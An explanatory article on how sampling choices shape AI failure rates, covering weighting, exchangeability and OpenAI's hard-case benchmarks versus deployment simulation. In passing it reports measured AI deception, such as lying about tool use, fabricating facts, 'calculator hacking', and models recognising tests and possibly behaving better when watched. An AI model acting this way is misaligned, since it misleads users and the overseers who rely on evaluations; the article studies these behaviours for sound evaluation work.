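# Balanced versus independent sampling in AI evaluation and red teaming

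## Failure rates and how test cases are drawn

Organisations that build or audit AI systems test them on a set of cases, each of which may be a question, a conversation, a coding task or an attack. The failure rate is the share of cases in which the system does what the test counts as a failure. Developers publish failure rates when they release a model, regulators read them, and researchers use them to compare systems. In red teaming, where people or programs deliberately try to make a system misbehave, a similar figure is called the attack success rate.

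A failure rate depends on both the system and how testers chose the cases. Testers can draw cases at random from real user conversations, so that rare kinds of conversation are also rare in the test. Or they can fix the mix of cases, for example by using the same number on every topic, equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, or only cases that an earlier model got wrong. There are good reasons for both practices, but the resulting failure rates for the same system can differ by a factor of fifty or more, and testers can correct for only some of the differences by calculation afterwards.

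### What the rate estimates

A tester who reports 3 failures in 2,000 conversations usually wants to learn about a larger set of conversations, most of which nobody has examined. The target population is that larger set, together with how often each kind of case occurs in it. The failure rate in the test is an estimate of the failure rate in the target population.

An attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed, meaning that a judge (a person or model) counts the response as a failure. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that what this rate estimates depends on the distribution of attack goals, the criterion for success, and the conditions under which the attacker works. They compare this to medicine, where nobody would call a new treatment better because its two-year survival rate is higher than the old treatment's three-year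 rate, however many patients took part.

A fixed benchmark can be used to estimate two quantities, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes in its *New Report* of February 2026. Benchmark accuracy is performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy have wider error bars because they also depend on which questions happened to be chosen, so two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, takes the broader view and treats the questions as a random draw from an infinite, unseen population. This assumption is useful, but benchmark developers do not usually draw their questions from any actual population.

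Some evaluators have a complete list of the cases in their population. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) treats 4,961 recorded coding sessions as the whole population and draws 3,000 of them uniformly, with replacement, in each of 1,000 simulated evaluations. Having the full set makes it possible to compute the true answer and check the estimates against it. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) calls for a written rule defining the population where no such list exists. One of its examples is legal requests that meet a stated inclusion rule about termination clauses in Ontario during a declared six-month period. Adding benchmark questions would make the benchmark score more precise, but it would not show how that score relates to the legal work.

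The target matters most when someone uses a failure rate to make a forecast. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates expected failures as the number of queries times the failure probability. It also shows how much the forecast depends on the definition of failure by computing it under three nested definitions, from harmful answers only to harmful answers, non-refusals and gibberish together. The probabilities come from 90 equally weighted prompts. Users do not send those prompts in equal numbers, if they send them at all, so a forecast for a real deployment also needs an argument that the prompts resemble what users send.

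The examples below use an invented population of one million conversations with a deployed assistant. Of these, 10,000 (1%) are high-risk, and the assistant fails in 10% of them, or 1,000 conversations. It fails in 0.01% of the other 990,000, or 99 conversations. The true failure rate is therefore 1,099 in a million, or about 0.11%. A real tester would not know any of these figures, except perhaps the sizes of the two groups.

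### Independent draws

Suppose the tester draws 2,000 conversations from the million, with every conversation equally likely on each draw. The draws are independent, meaning that, given the population, the choice or result of one gives no information about another. Each draw is a failure with probability *p*, here 0.0011, so the expected share of failures among *n* draws is also *p*, which makes the sample share an unbiased estimate of *p*. Unbiased means correct on average over many repeated samples, so the estimate from the tester's one sample may still differ from *p*. A typical sample of 2,000 would contain about 20 high-risk conversations, two of which fail, and most likely no failures among the ordinary ones.

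The standard error measures how far the estimate typically lies from its average over repeated samples. Its derivation is short. Score each case 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The variance of one score is *p*(1 − *p*). When the draws are independent, the variance of the sum is the sum of the variances, *np*(1 − *p*), with nothing to add for cases that move together. Dividing the sum by *n* to get a share divides the variance by *n*², and the square root gives the binomial standard error:

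standard error = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

The tester uses the observed failure rate for the unknown *p*, as Miller does for pass-or-fail questions. With *p* = 0.0011 and *n* = 2,000, the standard error is 0.074 percentage points, about two thirds of the failure rate. The standard error shrinks with the square root of *n*, so halving it takes four times as many cases.

The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, would run from about −0.04% to 0.26% here, but a failure rate can't be negative. The interval assumes a bell curve, which poorly describes a count that averages 2.2 and can only be 0, 1, 2 and so on. For rare failures, the standard error still describes the spread correctly, but testers need other methods to calculate the interval.

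The problem is clearest when no case fails, which happens in about 11% of independent samples of 2,000 from this population. The observed share is then zero and the formula returns a standard error of zero, so the system appears to be perfect. The tester can instead calculate how high the true failure rate could be before a clean result became implausible. If that rate is *p*, all *n* independent cases pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. By this "rule of three", a tester who sees no failures in *n* cases can put a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate. For 2,000 clean conversations the bound is 0.15%, which is above the true rate of 0.11%.

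The rule came to AI testing from medicine. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons who reported series of operations with zero complications to use it when *n* was above 30. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the exact version of the same bound to public sets of harmful prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely cited set, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would give no harmful answers to 520 independent prompts 59% of the time. At a true rate of 1%, this would happen only 0.5% of the time, so a result of zero is strong evidence against a rate that high.

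The bound applies only to the population that the test cases came from. Kaur shows mathematically that if a system fails only on a kind of case that is very rare in the test but makes up nearly all of real use, no number of clean test results limits the failure rate in use. Kaur also compared two benchmark prompt sets with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Kaur acknowledges that those queries represent ordinary use. The benchmarks may be closer to what real attackers send, but there seems to be no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

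### Runs of passes

When test conversations are drawn independently, past results don't change the chance that the next one fails. After 900 passes in a row, that chance is still 0.11%, as it was at the start. (A tester who does not know the failure rate should lower, not raise, their estimate of it after 900 passes.) Independence is easy to confuse with a tendency for results to even out. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes this error in roulette players, who believe after a long run of red that black is due. The paper explains that deviations are "merely diluted" as more results come in, although people expect chance to correct them.

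Tversky and Kahneman (1982) describe 50 children drawn at random from a population with an average IQ of 100. The first child tested has an IQ of 150. The other 49 are still expected to average 100, so they dilute the first score, and the expected average for the whole sample is 101. Many people answer 100, as if the other 49 would make up for the first.

The same happens with failures. Suppose one of the first 100 conversations fails, so the share of failures is 1%. The next 1,900 contain about 2.1 more failures on average, regardless of the early one, and the share falls to about 0.15%. After 20,000 conversations it is about 0.114%. The early failure still leaves the count about 0.9 above expectation, but that surplus is small relative to 20,000. A tester who keeps drawing will therefore see the share settle near the true rate without any later draw compensating for an earlier one. Trimming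 or topping up the sample to make it "look right" interferes with this process.

### Three kinds of balancing

A balanced sample is one whose make-up is chosen deliberately rather than left to chance. AI evaluation uses three forms of balancing, which affect the failure rate differently.

Balancing by category fixes how many cases come from each topic or type. Kaur describes a Chinese subset of SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, with 300 questions in each of seven categories. A tester who draws 1,000 high-risk and 1,000 ordinary conversations from the invented population is also balancing by category. This provides enough cases to estimate a separate rate for each category, whereas an independent sample of 2,000 would include about 20 high-risk conversations.

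Balancing by label fixes the numbers of harmful and harmless cases, most often at half each. Testers do this when evaluating classifiers that separate the two. Balancing does not change the error rate within each label, but it replaces the prevalence of harmful cases in the target population with a proportion the tester chose. This changes any figure that combines the two labels, including precision, the share of flagged cases that are harmful.

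A tester who balances by outcome keeps or drops each case based on how some model did on it, for instance by collecting 50 failures and 50 passes into one batch. Unlike a topic or label, an outcome doesn't exist until the system under test has answered, and it is what the test should measure. This batch shows a 50% failure rate for the model that supplied the outcomes, whether that model fails in one conversation out of three or one in a thousand.

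"Balanced" has a narrower meaning in survey statistics than in AI evaluation, which can mislead people who read work from both fields. In *Probability Sampling Designs*, Tillé and Wilhelm (2016) define a balanced sample as a random sample whose weighted totals match known population totals, such as the total number of employees when the units are firms. Balancing in AI evaluation, by contrast, often makes the raw sample less like the population.

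Tillé and Wilhelm reject the idea that a good sample must be a "scale copy" of the population, and recommend taking more of the units that are most uncertain. For AI evaluation, *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) similarly distinguishes the mixture of conditions that a tester samples from the target mixture that the result should describe. The two can differ by any amount, provided the analysis adjusts the result to the target mixture.

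### Weighting by inclusion probability

Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, gave a method that can estimate the population's failure rate when some cases are more likely to be sampled than others. It requires each case's inclusion probability, which is the chance that the case enters the sample. Each sampled case is weighted by the inverse of that probability, so a case with a one-in-ten chance represents itself and nine similar cases that were not sampled.

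Let the population have *N* cases. Write *y*ₖ for the result of case *k*, 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and πₖ for its inclusion probability. The estimate of the total number of failures adds up *y*ₖ/πₖ over the sampled cases. To see why this works, rewrite it as a sum over the whole population with a switch *I*ₖ, which is 1 if case *k* is in the sample and 0 if it is out:

estimated failures = sum over all *k* of *I*ₖ · *y*ₖ / πₖ

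Only the switches *I*ₖ are random, and by definition each averages πₖ over repeated samples. So each term averages πₖ · *y*ₖ / πₖ = *y*ₖ, and the sum averages to the true number of failures. Dividing by *N* gives the failure rate. The proof doesn't require the cases to be drawn independently. It does require every πₖ to be above zero, because a case that can never enter the sample contributes nothing to the estimate, whatever its weight. When all inclusion probabilities are equal, the weights cancel and the formula becomes the share of sampled cases that fail, as *Unequal probability sampling* notes.

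In the sample of 1,000 high-risk and 1,000 ordinary conversations, an average of 100 of the first group and 0.1 of the second fail, so the raw rate is about 5.0%, some 45 times the true one. Multiplying that rate by a million conversations would give about 50,000 failures instead of 1,099. To correct this, each conversation is weighted by the inverse of its inclusion probability. Those probabilities are 1,000 in 10,000 for high-risk conversations and 1,000 in 990,000 for ordinary ones, so the weights are 10 and 990. The weighted count is 100 × 10 + 0.1 × 990 = 1,099, or about 0.11% of a million.

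The standard error follows from the two groups separately. Each contributes its share of the population squared, times the binomial variance within the group:

√( 0.01² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000 + 0.99² × 0.0001 × 0.9999 / 1,000 ) = 0.00033

The weighted rate has a sampling error of 0.033 percentage points, less than half the 0.074 of an independent sample of the same size. An independent sample would need about 10,300 conversations to be as precise, so that is the effective sample size of the 2,000 balanced ones. Balancing by category made the raw rate useless as an estimate, but it made the weighted rate more precise than the same number of independent draws would have.

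The best split is unequal. Jerzy Neyman's 1934 rule, which Tillé and Wilhelm restate, makes each group's sample proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of results within it. Here, that means 465 cases from the high-risk group and 1,535 from the ordinary one. Sampling the groups in their natural proportions, 20 and 1,980, is barely more precise than drawing cases independently.

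| Sample from the invented population | High-risk and ordinary cases | Average raw rate | Average after weighting | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 independent draws | about 20 and 1,980 | 0.11% | no weights needed | 0.074 |
| Groups in natural proportion | 20 and 1,980 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.071 |
| Equal groups | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5.0% | 0.11% | 0.033 |
| Neyman's split | 465 and 1,535 | 2.3% | 0.11% | 0.029 |
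| 50 failures and 50 passes | not fixed | 50% | unknown without the population counts | none |

In the third row, the expected number of failures among the 1,000 ordinary conversations is 0.1, so about nine samples in ten have no ordinary failures. The weighted estimate in those samples is near 0.10%, and a tester who computes the standard error from the data gets about 0.01 points instead of 0.033. In most of the remaining samples, a single ordinary failure, with its weight of 990, raises the estimate to about 0.20%. The 0.033 correctly describes the spread over all these samples, but the tester sees only one of them. The rule of three is a useful check here because it shows that zero failures among 1,000 ordinary conversations is consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.3% in that group, which would put the overall rate near 0.4%.

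Weighting the batch of 50 failures and 50 passes requires the inclusion probability of each case. For a failure, this is 50 divided by the number of failures in the population, which the tester does not know and was running the test to find out. A tester who had already judged all million conversations could calculate the weights, which would be about 22 for a failure and 19,978 for a pass. For the same model and the same answers, however, these weights would only reproduce the 0.11% failure rate already used to calculate them.

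Test sets balanced by an old model's outcomes are of some use for a new model, because those outcomes are another way to sort the conversations into groups. But the resulting estimate is very imprecise. If the set includes 50 conversations that the old model passed, and the new model fails one of them, its estimated failure rate rises by two percentage points. If the tester keeps only the old model's failures, every conversation that the old model passed has an inclusion probability of zero, so the test will miss any failures by the new model on those conversations. Importance sampling, which deliberately draws rare failures with probabilities that the tester controls and records, avoids both problems.

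### Unbiased rates and correct error bars

An unbiased estimate of the failure rate requires inclusion probabilities that are known and above zero, while a correct standard error requires accounting correctly for how the cases depend on one another. A test can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

If a tester draws 200 conversations independently from the million and enters each one ten times in the results file, the share of failures is still unbiased, because every conversation had the same chance of being drawn. The binomial formula with *n* = 2,000, the number of rows, gives a standard error of 0.074 percentage points. The true standard error is 0.234 points, because the file contains only 200 independent cases. Treating questions about the same passage of text, or several attempts at one request, as independent is a milder version of the same mistake.

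In the opposite case, a tester's export tool drops high-risk conversations before sampling, perhaps for privacy. Two thousand independent draws from the remaining conversations give an average rate of 0.01% with a standard error of 0.022 percentage points. That standard error is correct, but only for the conversations that remain. *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (2026) gives the two usual reasons why some units in a survey have an inclusion probability of zero. One is undercoverage, where part of the population is missing from the list, such as households without internet in a web survey. The other is cut-off sampling, which deliberately leaves out units above or below some threshold. In both cases, more draws shrink the standard error but don't correct the bias from the missing units.

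Tillé and Wilhelm show that the weighted total is unbiased if every case has a nonzero chance of entering the sample. The standard formulas also estimate its variance without bias if every pair of cases has a nonzero chance of entering together, called the pair's joint inclusion probability. Taking every 500th conversation from a random starting point meets the first condition, since each conversation has one chance in 500 of being chosen. It fails the second, because two neighbouring conversations can never appear together. The estimated failure rate is therefore unbiased, but the sample alone does not yield an unbiased estimate of its variance, so the tester has to assume something about the order in which conversations arrive.

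### Exchangeable cases

Testers often defend their error bars by saying that the order of the cases does not matter, which is a weaker property than independence. A sequence of results is exchangeable if shuffling it leaves all its probabilities unchanged. For example, a failure followed by two passes is exactly as likely as two passes followed by a failure. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, but *Three Lectures on Probability and Statistics* (2016) points out that exchangeable results need not be independent.

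*Formal construction of some exchangeable structures* (2023) introduces the idea with the simplest example, drawing without replacement. If a pool of ten cases contains one failure, that failure is equally likely to come up on any draw, but once it has, all the remaining draws will pass. In a pool of a million the effect is negligible, so testers can treat the draws as independent.

A second example comes from *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (2025), which describes two urns with different mixtures of balls. One urn is picked at random, and all the draws are made from it, with replacement. Similarly, a company might have two versions of its assistant, one that fails in 0.02% of conversations and one that fails in 0.20%, and toss a coin to choose one for the whole test. Before the toss, every test conversation has the same 0.11% chance of failing,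 and their order doesn't matter. But they are not independent. If the first conversation fails, the worse version is ten times as likely as the better one to be the version under test, which raises the chance that the second conversation fails from 0.11% to 0.18%.

According to a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, every infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of independent sequences. *An elementary proof of de Finetti's Theorem* (2018) states the theorem for results that are either 0 or 1. For test cases that either pass or fail, this means that the failure rate is drawn once at random, and the cases are independent given that rate.

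With 2,000 conversations, the binomial formula gives a standard error of about 0.074 percentage points, but the true spread of the result around 0.11% is about 0.12 points. With 200,000 conversations, the formula gives 0.007 points, but the true spread is still 0.09, because the observed share settles at either 0.02% or 0.20%, not at their average. The formula is correct if the company wants the failure rate of the version it happened to test. If it wants the average over both versions, the formula understates the error, because the company has in effect sampled only one version.

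## OpenAI's hard production cases and its uniform samples of traffic

OpenAI tests its new models on two kinds of samples from its users' conversations. One consists of conversations on which earlier models did badly. The other is a uniform random sample of recent traffic, in which the new model writes the next answer. OpenAI publishes results from both in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. For GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, the harassment failure rates on the two samples differ by a factor of more than 300.

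### Conversations that earlier models got wrong

OpenAI calls the first test Production Benchmarks. Its cases are conversations from real use in nine categories of disallowed content, such as harassment, extremism and self-harm. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI built the set around cases its existing models did not yet handle well, and that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

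That makes the benchmark an example of outcome selection, or balancing by outcome, so weighting cannot turn its score into a failure rate for ordinary traffic.

Outcome selection also biases comparisons between models. Suppose an old and a new model each fail in 1% of conversations, and their failures are unrelated. On a set of the old model's failures, the old model fails every time and the new one fails 1% of the time, even though they are equally safe. The bias in OpenAI's benchmark should be much milder, because the cases come from more than one model and a model that failed once may pass on a rerun. But the benchmark still favours a new model whose weaknesses differ from those of its predecessors.

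OpenAI's hallucination test has a similar design, but its cases are ChatGPT conversations in which users flagged a factual error by an earlier model. On these cases, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often because it made more claims per response. Users can only flag errors they notice, so the set will rarely include plausible mistakes on subjects they don't know well.

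OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a later model, describes two measures on conversations where a user flagged an error: whether the new response contains any error, and whether it repeats the flagged one. The second measure especially favors new models, because even a model that was as unreliable overall as the old one would often make a different mistake.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

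A model that is not yet released has no traffic to sample. OpenAI's second test, deployment simulation, borrows the traffic of the model before it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. The testers draw user messages, or turns, uniformly at random from recent conversations with the deployed model. They keep each conversation up to and including the drawn message, which they call the prefix, and discard the rest.
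2. The new model writes the next answer to each prefix, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches these answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The testers add any new kinds to their list and fix a judge for each kind, in this case a language model with a set prompt. The share of answers that the judge flags is their forecast of the rate after release.
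5. After release, they run the same judges on real traffic. They check whether they missed an important kind of misbehaviour, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecasts were.

Every eligible turn is equally likely to be sampled, so the share of flagged answers estimates the failure rate per answer without weighting. A conversation with forty user messages has forty chances to be drawn. The share of users who ever see a failure could be much higher than the per-answer rate, since most people send more than one message.

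The new model writes only one answer per prefix, and the prefix comes from a conversation with the old model. The simulation therefore does not capture how the new model might have led the conversation somewhere else. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

Real prefixes also have the advantage of not looking like tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell real use from evaluations, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations. For traditional tests, such as coding benchmarks and staged scenarios designed to elicit deception, the figure was at least 98.9%. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. But this effect probably explains little of the difference between OpenAI's two harassment rates, because both come from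 real conversations.

### Two harassment rates for GPT-5.5

GPT-5.5 scored 0.822 on the harassment cases in Production Benchmarks, so it failed 17.8% of them. OpenAI estimated from the simulation that about 0.056% of conversation turns would contain an answer that potentially violates its harassment policy. The benchmark failure rate is about 320 times as high.

Most of the gap must come from the choice of cases, since few ChatGPT conversations involve harassment. If the benchmark cases were typical of difficult harassment conversations, and the same judge had scored both tests, at most 0.3% of turns could be that difficult (0.056 divided by 17.8). If the share were higher, those turns alone would produce more failures than the simulation showed across all traffic.

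The two rates also differ in what they count. The benchmark rate is the share of selected conversations in which the model gives an answer that OpenAI's policy disallows, while the simulated rate is the share of turns that an automated labeller marks as potential violations. False alarms matter more in the simulation because nearly all of its turns are harmless. If the labeller wrongly flagged 0.03% of harmless turns, false alarms would make up more than half of the 56. False alarms occur in the benchmark too. GPT-5.5's score on hate fell to 0.868, and OpenAI traced this to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.

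The simulation seems to underestimate harassment. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues report simulated rates of 39, 29 and 37 per 100,000 answers, against 70, 56 and 63 in real traffic after release. Each simulated rate is a little over half the real one. If the estimate for GPT-5.5 had the same bias, the true rate would be about 0.1%, and the benchmark rate would still be about 175 times as high. Taking more turns would not help much, because with 200,000 independent turns the standard error of a 0.056% rate is already only 0.005 percentage points. OpenAI warns in the card that its estimates sometimes have significant biases, and it expects fewer violations in the live product, where other safeguards also operate.

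### How well the forecasts did

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations between users and four versions of GPT-5 that reason before answering. The conversations date from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content, such as harassment or the encouragement of emotional dependence. Most of the other nine concern deceptive conduct, such as inventing the results of a search.

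For GPT-5.4, the team preregistered its forecasts and statistical tests, filing them publicly before seeing the outcomes. It filed the first version on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20, one day before any of its members looked at the real rates. The results for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective.

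The simplest test is whether each method correctly shows a rate going up or down. Among content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation gave the right direction in 12 of 13 cases, and the hard prompts from OpenAI's system cards did so in 7 of 13. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, and the whole difference between the methods comes from two categories, violent wrongdoing and extremism. The hard prompts gave the wrong direction for violent wrongdoing twice. In the three extremism cases, they showed no change because all the models scored perfectly, and Williams and colleagues counted each tie as a miss. Without the ties, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7 of 10, which is weak evidence that the simulation is better.

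A forecast of the rate itself is harder to get right, particularly from hard prompts, whose failure rates are on a different scale. To convert them, the researchers fitted a line for each category between the logarithm of the benchmark failure rate and the logarithm of the real rate, using the three earlier models. They then read off the value for GPT-5.4. Two fitted numbers from three points leave little room to check the fit. They also compared the simulation with a simpler forecast, that each rate would stay where it was for GPT-5.2. These are some of the results, in cases per 100,000 answers:

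| Category | GPT-5.2, real rate | Forecast from hard prompts | Forecast from simulation | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 56.0 | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 53.9 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | none | 198.2 | 206.8 |
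| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | none | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | none | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of that correlation arises because some categories of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, so repeating the previous rates as forecasts would also produce some correlation.

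The preregistered tests scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed count. If *K* of *N* sampled answers are failures and the forecast rate is *p*, the score is

−( *K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*) ) / *N*

and lower is better. The researchers took the difference in score between two methods for each category and averaged it. They then asked how often an average this favourable to the simulation would arise if each difference were equally likely to have had the opposite sign. For the nine categories with hard prompts there are 2⁹ = 512 combinations of signs, of which 24 give an average at least as favourable. This gives *p* = 0.0469.

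The researchers say that this *p*-value, which appears to favor the simulation narrowly, should not count as confirmatory. After seeing the outcomes, they found an error in their calculation of the forecasts from hard prompts. Correcting it improved those forecasts and raised *p* from 0.006 to 0.0469. The test also treats the nine signs as independent, although all nine forecasts come from one simulation of one model. A fault that lowers many simulated rates at once could shift several comparisons in the same direction.

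The simulation did not outperform the assumption that nothing would change. It was closer in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average (*p* = 0.6567). The fabricated facts category made the largest difference, and without it the average would favour the simulation. But dropping a category because of its result would be outcome selection in the analysis.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation predicted better than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. The first group matters most for safety. But sorting categories by how much they changed guarantees that a forecast of no change, which is what the previous rate amounts to, does badly in the first group and well in the second. Nobody knows before release which group a category will fall into.

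### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The simulation showed a drop from GPT-5.2's rate, but the real rate more than tripled.

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because users' conversations have changed since the testers sampled them. To separate these two errors, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 in the simulated environment on prefixes from its own traffic after release. This run differs from GPT-5.4's real answers only in the environment, and from the original forecast only in the prefixes, so each comparison gives a ratio for one source of error. Multiplying the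 two ratios gives the total error, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

The change in prefixes never caused an error of more than about 2.5-fold, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the error for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference, since fixed, between the software they used to generate answers and the software behind the live product. This is fairly encouraging for the method, because engineers can improve a simulation but cannot stop users from changing their habits. It also means that the generated answers for this category were wrong even though the uniform sample of prefixes worked as intended.

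Calculator hacking is also the method's main success at finding a new kind of misaligned behaviour. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and researchers later ran the automated audit on a simulation of that release. The audit would have found the behaviour in advance. For GPT-5.4, the researchers preregistered the hypothesis that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of answers. A new kind occurring at that rate would appear about 20 times in 700,000 samples, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were up to ten unknown kinds, the total chance of missing one would be up to 5%. The audit found no new kinds. The calculation assumes that the audit catches every kind that appears at least ten times, but the evidence for this comes from one fairly common behaviour.

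### WildChat as a public substitute

Only OpenAI can sample its own traffic, so Williams and colleagues tested what outsiders could do by repeating the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered free access to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to people who agreed to the release of their anonymised chats. The researchers drew 100,000 of these conversations at random and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final answer.

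Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those from recent OpenAI traffic (*p* = 0.000142). In 63.9% of comparisons, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less, where guessing would give 50%. For most categories, they were within a factor of three of the real rate. This is surprisingly good, given that the conversations were two or three years old and came from users of much weaker models.

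Outside auditors also usually can't read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Judges use this reasoning to identify several categories of deception. For instance, they can recognise a fabricated fact when the reasoning shows that the model doubted what it then stated. Without the chain of thought, the average error in these categories rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, but the difference was not statistically significant.

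The WildChat sample is also uniform, like OpenAI's, but it represents people who used WildChat in 2023 and 2024 rather than today's users. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models better than other companies', since its users were talking to ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues encourage other developers to check this against their own traffic.

### What a uniform sample misses

Rare failures are the most obvious gap in uniform samples. OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At exactly that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages would contain one case on average and would have a 37% chance of containing none. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations has less than a 10% chance of including it. They suggest skewing the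 sample towards risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, which a later section describes.

Some conversations had zero probability of being included in the sample. The study left out users who do not allow OpenAI to use their data for model improvement, conversations with file attachments, and Temporary Chats, which users can choose for conversations they do not want to keep. It also left out ChatGPT Enterprise, software that calls the models through OpenAI's API, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. People who want help with something illegal may prefer Temporary Chats, in which case the simulated rates would be too low for ChatGPT as a whole.

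Traffic also changes over time. In the typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models. Some of this variation may reflect changes OpenAI made to the models' standing instructions during the period. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling only the most recent traffic. That would not help if a new model can do things its predecessor could not, since users will start to make requests that appear in no old conversation.

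The study's error bars are binomial, which is correct for independent draws of turns from a fixed period, even when some users contribute many turns. But these error bars leave out some of the uncertainty in forecasting the next period. If 20 persistent users cause half of the harassment failures in one month, for example, the next month's rate depends heavily on whether those 20 come back. To include that uncertainty, a tester has to treat users, rather than turns, as the independent units.

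### Why OpenAI keeps the hard cases

OpenAI introduced Production Benchmarks because its models had scored almost perfectly on its earlier tests, and a test that every model passes cannot be used to tell which one is better. Uniform samples of traffic have a similar problem, because almost every answer in them passes.

A tester can detect an improvement with far fewer hard cases than turns of uniformly sampled traffic, provided that progress on the hard cases carries over to ordinary conversations. Suppose a new model cuts harassment failures by a tenth, both on the benchmark and in real use. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the 5% significance level, a tester with independent samples for the two models would need about 7,000 hard cases per model, starting from a failure rate of 17.8%. With uniformly sampled traffic, starting from 0.056%, the tester would need about 2.7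 million turns per model.

For harassment, the benchmark failure rate seems to have tracked the real rate. Both rose from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, fell with GPT-5.2 and rose with GPT-5.4, though the benchmark's last rise was slight. The simulation missed that last rise. The converted benchmark score also forecast GPT-5.4's harassment rate more accurately than the simulation did. The real rate was 63.4, and the benchmark forecast was 47.6, compared with 36.5 from the simulation.

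Extremism is the counterexample. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all had perfect scores on the hard extremism prompts, while the rate in real traffic went from 2.0 to 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000. A set of hard cases can become too easy, and its scores then don't reflect changes like the nearly sixfold rise from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

Hard cases are also the only practical way to test for harms that are too rare or too serious to wait for in ordinary traffic. OpenAI rates traditional tests as better for rare, severe failures and the simulation as better for the range of problems likely to appear in everyday use, and it continues to run both. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did as well as or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the hard cases.

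### Simulating internal coding work

OpenAI also simulates how its own employees use Codex. This is harder than simulating a chat, because a coding agent may call hundreds of tools that read or change files, and running an untested model on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Another language model therefore supplies the tools' responses. To make these realistic, OpenAI gives this model the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some network services.

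Williams and colleagues measured how realistic the simulations were by showing a judge the real and simulated versions of the same session. At first the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one only 11.6% of the time. With all the additions this rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give. In the later simulation of GPT-6 Astra the figure was 42.6%.

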